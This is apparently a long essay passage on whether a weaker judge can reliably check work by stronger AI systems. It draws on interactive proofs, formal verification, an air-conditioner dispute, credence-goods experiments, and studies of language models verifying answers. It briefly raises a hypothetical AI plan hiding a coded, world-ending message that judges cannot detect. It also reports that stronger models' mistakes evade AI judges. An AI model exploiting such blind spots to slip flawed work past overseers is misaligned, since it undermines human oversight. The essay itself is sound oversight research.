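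Satisfiability shows why the second type of claim is harder to prove. Adding a fifth condition, "A or B, or not C", to the earlier formula leaves it with no solution. Writing down a solution was enough to prove that the original formula had one, but proving that the new formula has none requires ruling out all eight combinations, either one by one or with an argument that covers them all. A short argument works here. The third and fourth conditions force B to be false, and the second then forces A to be false. With A and B both false, the first condition requires C to be true and the fifth requires it to be false. Most computer scientists believe that for some large formulas with no solution, there is no short argument of any kind. This is the conjecture that NP ≠ co-NP, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

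One commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden, coded message capable of ending the world. Even if the plan contains no such message, the judge can't easily verify that by reading the plan. But co-NP, like NP, classifies problems by their hardest cases. Particular programs can have short proofs of correctness, especially if the programmer wrote them with a proof in mind, and the judge can refuse programs that come without one.

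A judge can also do much better than the conjecture suggests if she can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a judge with ordinary computing power exchanges messages with a prover who has unlimited power and whom she does not trust, and she chooses some of her questions at random. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover can convince her of a false one except with a small probability, which she can make as small as she likes by repeating the exchange.

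To check the claim that a formula has no solution, the exchange begins by turning the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. The condition "not A, or B" becomes 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), which is 0 when A is true and B is false and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the conditions together gives a polynomial *g* that equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other combination of values. If the formula has no solution, the values of *g* over all the combinations add to zero.

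With 100 variables, the judge can't add up all 2¹⁰⁰ values, so the prover sends her a polynomial *s*(*a*), which is supposed to be the sum of *g* over every variable except *a*. She checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the claimed total. Then she picks a random number *r* from a very large range and asks the prover to justify the value *s*(*r*) in the same way, using the next variable. After 100 rounds, every variable has a random value, and she can calculate *g* for those values herself.

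If the true total is not zero, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the real one would fail the judge's check. Two different polynomials of modest degree agree at only a few points, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at *r*. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and so on until the judge calculates the last value herself and sees that it doesn't match. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions, with arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, a false claim has less than one chance in 10²⁵ of surviving.

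In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs reach much further than this. The theorem is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP. It also contains questions about strategy, such as whether a player of a suitable board game has a move that wins against every reply. (The commenter with the coded message thought that recognising the first half of a plan to take over the world might be a question of roughly this kind.)

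The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and it is probably the best theoretical reason to think that a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system. But the judge needs an exact statement of the question and random numbers that the prover can't predict. The honest prover also needs enormous computing power. In the first round of the example, it has to add about 10³⁰ values, which no real AI system could do by brute force.

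A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* mentioned a related theorem that covers a larger class of questions, for which the judge checks randomly chosen parts of an extremely long proof. Another commenter thought this line of reasoning was misguided because people have no idea how to verify the solution, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

### Questions without a written test

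Wentworth made a similar point in the same discussion, arguing that most real-world problems are outside NP. Suppose he wants to buy the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. To state this problem in the theory's terms, he would have to write a test that only the best refrigerator passes, and he has no idea how to do that. Even a perfect simulation of himself inside the test wouldn't help, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses is the same as his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

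One commenter replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Some computational problems, such as counting the solutions of a formula, probably lie outside NP. It is still easy to describe a very slow program that counts them by trying every combination. But nobody can describe a program, however slow, that chooses the best refrigerator. If someone could write a quickly computable formula for scoring refrigerators, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score them all and pick the highest. The commenter concluded that complexity classes have little bearing on the question.

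That seems right, and it weakens arguments on both sides. Supporters of the premise can't use P ≠ NP as evidence that people can judge refrigerators or safety proposals, and critics can't use the halting problem as evidence that people can't. The lack of a written test doesn't show that judging is difficult either, since people can recognise a comfortable chair without one.

In some of Wentworth's other examples, the difficulty is instead missing information. He described reading a paper which claims that a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. It is reasonably clear what would make the claim true, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to settle it. He also imagined being one of 100 workers on an expensive product that fails if any of them makes a mistake. When it fails, he can't tell whether his own part was to blame. In both cases a judge could get the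 missing information by paying for more experiments or a long investigation, but no experiment can reveal the refrigerator buyer's values until he has some idea of what to measure.

### Who writes the specification

People most often try to write the test down when the work being judged is software. In formal verification, the test is a specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof that the software meets it. If the specification is right, a judge can check the claim that the software has no flaw, and an adversary gains nothing by writing a clever but invalid proof.

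Few people prove their code correct, and Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, notes that even most developers of medical devices and aircraft software don't. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributes this mainly to the labour of writing proofs. The makers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of code correct and wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. But language models are getting good at writing them, and their mistakes do little harm because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Kleppmann therefore expects formal verification to become much cheaper and go mainstream. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

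Wentworth thinks a specification takes at least as much work as the code, while Kleppmann considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". Both can be right, because the code may take much less work than the proof. Suppose the code takes a week to write, the specification another week and the proof 20 weeks. If AI systems produce the code and the proof, the person still spends a week on the specification, so judging the code takes her as long as writing it would have. But her judgment is more reliable, because she gets a proof of correctness, and doing all the work herself would have taken 22 weeks.

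Some programs are harder to specify than others. The specification for a program that sorts a list only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, however complicated the sorting method is. But *Formal Verification for Software* argues that once a program has enough complicated features, its specification is as complicated as the program itself. That supports Wentworth's view for programs like a social network. Even for those, a developer could prove narrower properties that are short to describe, such as that the program never reads memory outside the area set aside for it.

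Short specifications can also be wrong. If the sorting specification omits the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it, and the proof will be valid. Kleppmann accepts that as proofs become automatic, the difficulty will move to making sure that people have proved the properties they care about. He suggests that AI systems could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable but gives no evidence for this, and a judge who relies on the translation is trusting an AI system at the one step that the proof checker doesn't cover.

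*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* proposes reducing the risk by verifying whole systems. A wrong specification for an internal part is then likely to make the proof of the whole system fail, so people mainly have to get the outermost specification right, but nobody knows how to write that specification for AI systems. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, adds that conventional software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some of the risk will remain in systems that people train rather than program.

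The researcher with the safety proposal could still use these methods on part of it. An AI system could prove that the code carries out the training procedure in the proposal, and she could check the proof without being able to write the code or the proof herself. To get a proof that the procedure will produce a safe system, she would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof checker.

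## Whether judging quality takes the skill to produce it

Nobody can write down a test for the best refrigerator, but people buy refrigerators all the time and are mostly content with them. They also choose dentists, hire accountants and argue about which footballer is better. If people usually judge well without the skills of those whose work they judge, then everyday experience supports the premise that judging is easier than doing, even if the theory of computation has little bearing on it.

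### Sports, smartphones and employees

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that any sport worth watching must be easy to judge and hard to play. Most of the audience has to be able to see who is ahead and who has just done something brilliant, and the best players have to be far better than everyone else. He also argued that a buyer can compare two smartphones far more easily than she could build a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice they are to hold. Companies, too, spend much less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If these evaluations were uninformative, Leike reasoned, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped evaluations would outcompete the rest.

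The sports example proves less than it seems to. People mostly watch sports they can follow, so spectator sports tend to be the ones that are easy to judge. Spectators also rely heavily on counts that come with the game. Leike's examples include the score in soccer, the gold earned in a computer game and the pieces left on a chessboard, and he conceded that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult. Much of what makes a sport hard to play is physical, and a tennis fan can understand a match well without a champion's speed and coordination. Writing a safety proposal requires little besides knowledge and reasoning, which the judge needs too.

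Christiano's examples are closer to research. When a reader of his 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky asked for examples, he wrote that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. He also thought it easier to verify a physics theory than to invent one, and easier to verify that a quantum computer works than to build one.

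Christiano attached conditions to several of these examples. Judging software is easier if the judge can use the program, get clear explanations of it and have the programmer write good tests. Judging a machine learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, which other researchers might supply by repeating the work. His mediocre computer scientist also has years of training in the field. The example is good evidence that judging takes less skill than producing, but it gives no reason to think an outsider could judge the work.

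### Knowing what to ask

Wentworth replied that in most fields expertise is no easier to verify than to generate, because the hard part is working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which also takes expertise. He pointed to two of his own essays for examples. *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) discusses Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for the farmer's knowledge, but he had no way to tell it from the useless remedies others were offering.

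*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives a modern version. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos has the money, but he can't tell that person apart from the thousands of others who claim to know how, many of them sincerely.

Another participant objected that someone who knows nothing about programming can still check whether a hack works more easily than they could devise it. Wentworth answered that a good programmer also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later. An outsider wouldn't think to ask about that, and would approve code that works today but causes trouble for years.

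The cancer example is partly about timing. Bezos could pay for a clinical trial of a finished drug and learn fairly reliably whether it works, without becoming a biologist. But he can't pick the right person before there is a drug to test. The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew a related distinction in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but on the day they can see whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, they have a good reason to trust the astronomer about the next one.

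Readers of *What Money Cannot Buy* suggested ways for an outsider to choose between experts before the results are in. One was to look at how the experts argue, because genuine experts tend to correct popular misconceptions and leave fewer objections unanswered. Others replied that plenty of frauds also sell their products by "correcting" what everyone believes, and that this method can't separate experts from people who sincerely but wrongly think they are experts. A judge also needs some skill to tell whether an answer meets an objection. Wentworth's diagnosis seems right for cases like these, where an outsider has to decide early, but weaker where she can wait for the results.

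### The air conditioner dispute

In April 2022 Wentworth looked up the best-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of five. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* he argued that it had a major flaw hardly any of its buyers had noticed.

The air conditioner had only one hose. A one-hose machine draws in air from the room, splits it into two streams and pumps heat from one to the other. The cool stream goes back into the room and the hot stream goes out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air blown out, which undoes some of the cooling. A two-hose machine avoids this by drawing in outdoor air, heating it and blowing it back out. None of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned the problem. Buyers felt cool air coming from the machine and did not connect the machine with the warm air leaking in elsewhere.

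More broadly, he expected that slow progress in AI would not give people much more chance to fix its dangerous problems, because companies fix the problems that customers notice and others can last indefinitely.

Christiano thought the flaw was real but modest. The exhaust air is much hotter than the outdoor air that replaces it, so the machine still removes heat overall. If the indoor, outdoor and exhaust temperatures are *T*ᵢ, *T*ₒ and *T*ₑ, each unit of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to *T*ₑ − *T*ᵢ, and the outdoor air that replaces it brings in heat in proportion to *T*ₒ − *T*ᵢ. The share of the cooling lost is therefore (*T*ₒ − *T*ᵢ) / (*T*ₑ − *T*ᵢ). If it is 80°F inside, 90°F outside and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 20%. Christiano put it at 25 to 30% in practice and thought many buyers would reasonably accept that for a machine that was easier to set up.

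He also cited official efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter, which had found little difference between one-hose and two-hose models. Wentworth guessed at a flaw in the Wirecutter test, and Christiano showed that the guess was wrong. But it then turned out that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating had a weakness too. The US Department of Energy calculates it from tests at two outdoor temperatures, both at 80°F indoors. The test at 83°F, when leaking air hardly matters, gets 80% of the weight, and the test at 95°F gets only 20%.

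Christiano agreed that the rating was too generous to one-hose machines, but his own estimate stayed at 25 to 30%. He thought buyers might overrate these machines by only about 10%, because they judge an air conditioner by how cool the room feels, and the leaking air warms that room too.

Wentworth's *Preregistration* describes an experiment he planned to run on his own one-hose air conditioner. He would add a second, cardboard hose and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his best guess was that it would double it. Christiano predicted an increase of 33 to 43%.

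Both were wrong, as Wentworth reported that June in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. The second hose increased the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the air conditioner off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were keeping it cool, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the difference he had measured.

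| Fan setting | One hose | Two hoses | Increase | Increase after subtracting 13.1°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% | 28% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% | 63% |

The last column is one way to correct for this. Wentworth instead compared the room's temperature on high fan with its temperature when the machine was off, and found that one hose had cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which matched his original guess. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it beforehand. The gap between his figure and the 63% is another reason for suspicion, as is the outdoor temperature, which was a few degrees lower during the test with the machine off. Christiano's own formula gives Wentworth some support, however. The exhaust was only about 99°F, far below the 130°F that Christiano had assumed, and with the measured temperatures the formula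 predicts an increase of between 75 and 180%.

The argument continued after the experiment. A reader who had designed consumer products pointed out that even with one hose the machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is what people buy it to do. The reader added that manufacturers have to limit box sizes and prices, and that anyone who wants two hoses can buy them. Wentworth replied that a hose costs at most $20 and the machine $300 to $500, so buyers who understood the problem would pay for the second hose. Another critic, in the discussion of *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, accused him of overvaluing his own intelligence and undervaluing institutional knowledge, including that of the Amazon marketplace.

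Independent tests partly support both sides. The testing site RTINGS says in its *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review* that the single hose makes the machine more compact but hurts its performance and efficiency. Yet RTINGS's *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* finds a two-hose model "pretty evenly matched" with the Black+Decker and calls the performance of both mediocre. The owner of a different two-hose machine took rough measurements and described severe air leaks inside it in *Beware the dual-hose portable AC / heat pump*. A buyer who knew to ask about hoses could therefore still have bought a bad machine.

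Neither Wentworth nor Christiano could have designed an air conditioner, but both understood the flaw once they had thought about where the air went. That took some physics and a few hours of reading, far less than designing the machine would take. The dispute therefore supports the claim that judging is easier than producing. It also shows how hard judging can be, since two capable people who cared about the answer both predicted the result wrongly, and the measurement they had agreed on mostly measured something else.

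The example is little evidence of how common such flaws are, since Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked it. But it does show that customers can pay hundreds of dollars for a product and rate it highly without ever noticing that it wastes much of the work it does.

### Better than making it yourself

Several people answered Wentworth by asking what the buyer's alternative was. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, but could make neither. People can do far more with products made by others than if they had to make everything themselves, and the commenter thought this was enough to make delegation worthwhile. Another said that when they looked into a popular product, they usually found clever features they had not known about rather than hidden faults.

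Wentworth can accept all of this. He says the engineers who design a product often already know its faults, and know they are making compromises that a fully informed customer would reject. His example is programmers at large technology companies, most of whom, in his experience, will happily explain how bad their own software is. If so, some people do know enough to judge the product, but they work for the company that sells it.

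Comparing a product with what the buyer could make works for goods that people need. Someone who needs a refrigerator will do better with a flawed one from a shop than with anything they could build. But for many goods, the realistic alternative is to go without. Leike named nutritional supplements as an exception to the premise, because they often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their sellers claim, and finding out requires expensive laboratory equipment. A buyer who couldn't make a better supplement would still be healthier taking none than taking a bad one.

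The researcher can also turn down the safety proposal. Approving it makes sense only if it is likely to be better than what the company would do otherwise, which may be to delay the next system or train it by a method people understand better.

### When using the product doesn't help

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A shopper can see whether a dress suits her, but has to open a can of tuna to find out how it tastes. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which the buyer can't judge at reasonable cost even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in the same way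 whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't tell from his recovery whether he needed the operation.

One product can have qualities of all three types. Shoppers can see an air conditioner's size in the shop and feel whether it cools the room at home, but most will never learn how much of the cooling it wastes. Wentworth's argument is strongest for qualities of this last type, while Leike's examples mostly concern the other two.

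Expert services have many credence qualities because the same person often diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical paper on such relationships, focuses on cases where the client knows less than the expert, both know it, and their interests don't fully match. Economists can measure what happens in these cases by creating a problem whose correct solution they already know.

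Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested computer repair shops in Austria for *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016). They brought in computers with a fault they had created and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay the bill. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, although the fault was the same. The shops raised the bill mainly by fitting unnecessary parts and charging for more hours of work. In either case, the customer would have gone home with a working computer and no reason to complain.

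For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Dentists with more competitors nearby were no less likely to recommend it, but those with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free appointments, were more likely to do so.

That patient could have reduced his risk of unnecessary treatment without learning any dentistry. If he had asked three of these dentists at random and followed the majority, the risk would have fallen from 28% to 19%, or to about 14% with five dentists. This would have worked because most of the dentists were right about him. It wouldn't help a patient whose teeth looked bad to most dentists but were fine, and every extra opinion costs money.

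The experiments show that competition and satisfied customers don't prevent this kind of fault, at least when sellers can profit from it. 72% of the dentists gave the patient good advice, so the experiments don't show that most expert services are bad. The sellers also had a motive to mislead, but an honest mistake in a safety proposal could be just as hard to notice.

### What experts can and can't judge

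The best-known psychological argument that judging and producing require the same skills comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), they gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this gap by arguing that someone who lacks the knowledge to give the right answers also lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

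Critics have argued that much of this pattern is statistical. The bottom quarter of any group has, by definition, an average rank of about the 12th percentile. If everyone in the group guesses that they are somewhat above average, whatever their real ability, the worst performers will seem far too confident and the best too modest. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a version of this criticism in 2002. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) measured the intelligence of 929 people, used methods that avoid the problem and found little sign of the effect. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) found in much larger samples that poor performers really were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were right.

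In another part of the original study, which bears more directly on the premise, Kruger and Dunning had some of the students grade other people's grammar tests. The weakest students graded less accurately than the strongest, and they didn't lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better answers than their own. The experiment was small, and judging and producing are unusually alike in grammar, because the whole task is to choose the correct sentence. But when the two are this similar, it's hard to see how someone could be much better at one than at the other.

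The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans studied people who can judge work they can't do themselves. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. Collins had spent about three decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics himself. In one test, he and a physicist from the field each wrote answers to a set of technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify which of the two was the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two chose Collins.

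The result suggests that someone can understand a difficult science well enough to discuss it with its practitioners without being able to practise it. It doesn't show that Collins could have spotted a flaw in a detector's design, which would be a harder test and closer to what the researcher has to do. It also gives little reason to think that the ability to judge can be learned quickly, since Collins took about as long to learn to talk about the field as many physicists take to make a career in it.

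Long experience does not guarantee good judgement either. From 2005 to 2008, Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, tested the judges at a large Californian wine competition by including three samples from the same bottle among the wines they tasted. Only about 10% of the judges consistently put the three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one sample a bronze and another a gold.

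Hiring is a better test of how well judgements predict outcomes. Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies in 2022 and estimated that scores from structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. On the usual statistical assumptions, an employer who interviews two candidates and hires the one with the higher score will get the better worker about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

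Judging people who already work for the company is not much easier. A 1996 review by Chockalingam Viswesvaran and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees, which means the supervisors would agree about which of two employees was better roughly two-thirds of the time. Leike was right that these evaluations aren't random. They are useful to a company that makes hundreds of such decisions and can tolerate many mistakes, but they are too unreliable to justify approving a safety method.

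Judgements about the distant future may be worse still. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities for political and economic events. According to a summary quoted on the blog Isegoria, the experts did worse on one measure than if they had assigned the same probability to all three possible outcomes of each question.

### When outsiders judge well

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, set out their points of agreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that a person's intuitive judgement deserves trust when the situation has regular patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them from prompt, clear feedback. Chess players get this kind of feedback, but people forecasting politics ten years ahead do not. The two conditions apply to customers as well as experts.

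Someone who can't make the thing she is judging benefits most from quick outcomes. If a result shows up soon and she can see it for herself, she can judge it without knowing how the producer achieved it. Repeated purchases also help her judge for herself, because she can compare results, drop bad suppliers and learn what to look for. But repetition only helps with qualities that using the product reveals, so she won't learn what is in a supplement by buying it a hundred times.

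Reputations let the customer use outcomes that other people have seen, and they work well for restaurants. They fail when customers can't detect a flaw, as with the air conditioner rated 4.7 stars, because a thousand such customers can't detect it any better than one. Rival experts can supply knowledge that customers lack, as long as they don't share the same mistakes or the same reasons to mislead. The customer still has to judge which expert to believe, but she may only need to notice that they disagree.

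Relying on tests that others have built requires the least of a buyer. Gallagher, who reviews air conditioners for the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that it has tested 45 of them and buys every one it tests rather than accepting free samples. Someone who follows its recommendations is choosing well, but Which? did most of the judging in its laboratory. The same is true of the smartphone buyers in Leike's example, who rely on reviewers' judgement. These buyers only have to judge whether the institution doing the testing deserves their trust. The energy rating shows that even a careful official test can give most weight to conditions in which the flaw barely appears.

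Much of the everyday evidence for the premise therefore concerns people who have institutions to help them, and those institutions took decades to build, usually after many customers had suffered from bad products. The researcher with the safety proposal has fewer such institutions to rely on. The flaw may not show until the company trains a much more powerful system, and she can't try that several times. An AI system could earn a good reputation on tasks with quick outcomes and still be wrong about this proposal. She could ask other AI systems for a second opinion, but systems trained on similar data may share its mistakes. She can also run tests that other researchers have built, but they will help only if one of those researchers knew what to test for.

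## How well AI models judge compared with how well they produce

A second opinion from another AI system is more useful if that system judges well and can spot mistakes it would have made itself. Researchers can measure both abilities on questions with known answers. They have language models answer each question many times, then have the same models or different ones decide which answers are right.

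### Two quantities with the same name

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right four times, an accuracy of 40%. A judge reads the ten answers and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Picking one of the five accepted answers at random then gives a right answer 60% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points. A perfect judge would accept only the four right answers, for a gain of 60 points.

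Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the 20 points the generation-verification gap. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for the 40 points between the judge's choice and the best answer in the sample. A better judge raises the first number and lowers the second, so it is clearer to call them the gain and the shortfall.

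To get the gain, take the formula for the thousand safety proposals, which gives the share of accepted work that is good, and subtract the share that was good to begin with:

gain = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p*.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this version and finds that it predicts fairly well how much accuracy improves when a model keeps answering until a judge accepts an answer, up to a limit of ten attempts.

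The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers (*t*) than of the wrong ones (*f*). A judge that accepts 50% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones still adds about half a point to the 40%. A positive gain therefore shows only that the judge does better than chance, not that judging is easier than producing. A small gain doesn't prove that the judge is bad, since a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also report the gain as a share of the possible improvement, which is a third in the example.

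Neither number reflects the computing power required. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, doing better than a simple majority vote among a model's answers can take 10 to 128 times as much computing power per question.

### Models that judge their own answers

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all from 2024 or earlier. They had each model write 128 answers to each question and then judge every one. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. Larger models usually gained something, and with some methods of judging, the share of the possible improvement they achieved rose steadily with the computing power used to train them.

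No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point from judging answers to 3,610 trivia questions, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. This fits Song and colleagues' starting hypothesis that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that judging adds little.

The results for sudoku were less expected, because only the largest models gained much, even on four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model went from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models did not improve. A short program can check a sudoku perfectly, but these smaller models could not check one well enough to benefit. The theory of computation describes how much work a correct program must do to check an answer, but it does not predict whether a particular language model will check it correctly.

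In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues were more pessimistic about models of the same period. They argued that training these models to reproduce expert work can teach them to produce things they don't understand. In their experiments, models often did better than people at producing text and images but worse at answering questions about them. However, a model that is a worse judge than a person can still gain from judging its own work.

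Some later papers report that models judge better than they produce. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, found that the verifier typically outperforms the solver. However, their verifier picks one answer from several, so this is again a positive gain. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a positive gap from majority voting, which chooses the most common answer without any model reading them. Some of the measured skill at judging may therefore come from having many answers, whose random errors tend to cancel out.

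Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of closely related models, and most from judging those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

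One explanation is that a model tends to judge its own mistakes correct. Another is that the strongest models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2% for older families. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can catch, asking it to check again won't help much.

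Both explanations are probably partly right. The second doesn't easily explain another of the researchers' findings, that a judge accepted more wrong answers from a different model when that model's solutions were more like the judge's own. But strong models may produce similar solutions, and their mistakes could be harder for any judge to see.

Maths and logic problems gave larger gains than questions about facts. Lu and colleagues also included matrix multiplication, and mistakenly thought that checking it offered no shortcut. A well-known check is to multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This takes far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication, but it only helps a judge that knows about it and uses it.

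### When the other model is stronger

The researcher with the safety proposal is judging work by a system more capable than she is, so the most relevant experiments vary the strength of the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They gave each judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

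Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' mistakes were much harder to catch. In maths, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so harder problems alone don't explain the difference. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from there.

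The gain depends heavily on these rates. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 87% of the accepted answers are right. If it rejects 17%, that share falls to 73%, only three points higher than without a judge.

A better judge did not help much. With strong generators, GPT-4o added at most about ten points in maths, not much more than a seven-billion-parameter model did. All these models are now well behind the best systems, but better judges won't necessarily bring larger gains, because the systems they judge are improving too. Song and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models, where the gain rose with the judge's ability and fell with the generator's.

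Zhou and colleagues also found that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a right answer contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Because this way of judging requires producing an answer, it has little advantage on problems the judge can't solve. It is also a poor analogy for the researcher's situation, since she can't write her own proposal to compare with the one she received.

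Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect. If a benchmark lists the wrong answer, a strong model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, and so does a judge that accepts its answer. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, faulty keys account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. They could explain some of the drop from 68% to 17%, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

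In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that an imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it, and when the training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to supply it sooner than the ability to confirm it. Both findings suggest that judging simple facts is easier than producing them, which conflicts with the trivia result and is the reverse of what West and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest.

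They also tested newer commercial models on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. This comparison favors judging, because random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce the right score. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect record earns 100, the model earns 68 for judging, still higher than the 50 it earns for producing scores.

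The two findings may be compatible. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A wrong score presumably seems plausible to the model that produced it, so the model may well accept it when asked, whereas a wrong score from someone else is easier to reject. This is only the most likely explanation, because the studies also used very different models.

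Even the better of these results falls far short of what the researcher needs. If a judge with GPT 5.4's error rates reviewed 1,000 safety proposals of which 50 were good, it would accept 40 good ones and 114 bad ones, so only 26% of its approvals would be right. Its mistakes would also be systematic. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Commercial models made a similar mistake with the weekly pop charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting one chosen at random from the top ten.

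Longer reasoning did not improve overall accuracy at judging these facts. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### Combining several weak judges

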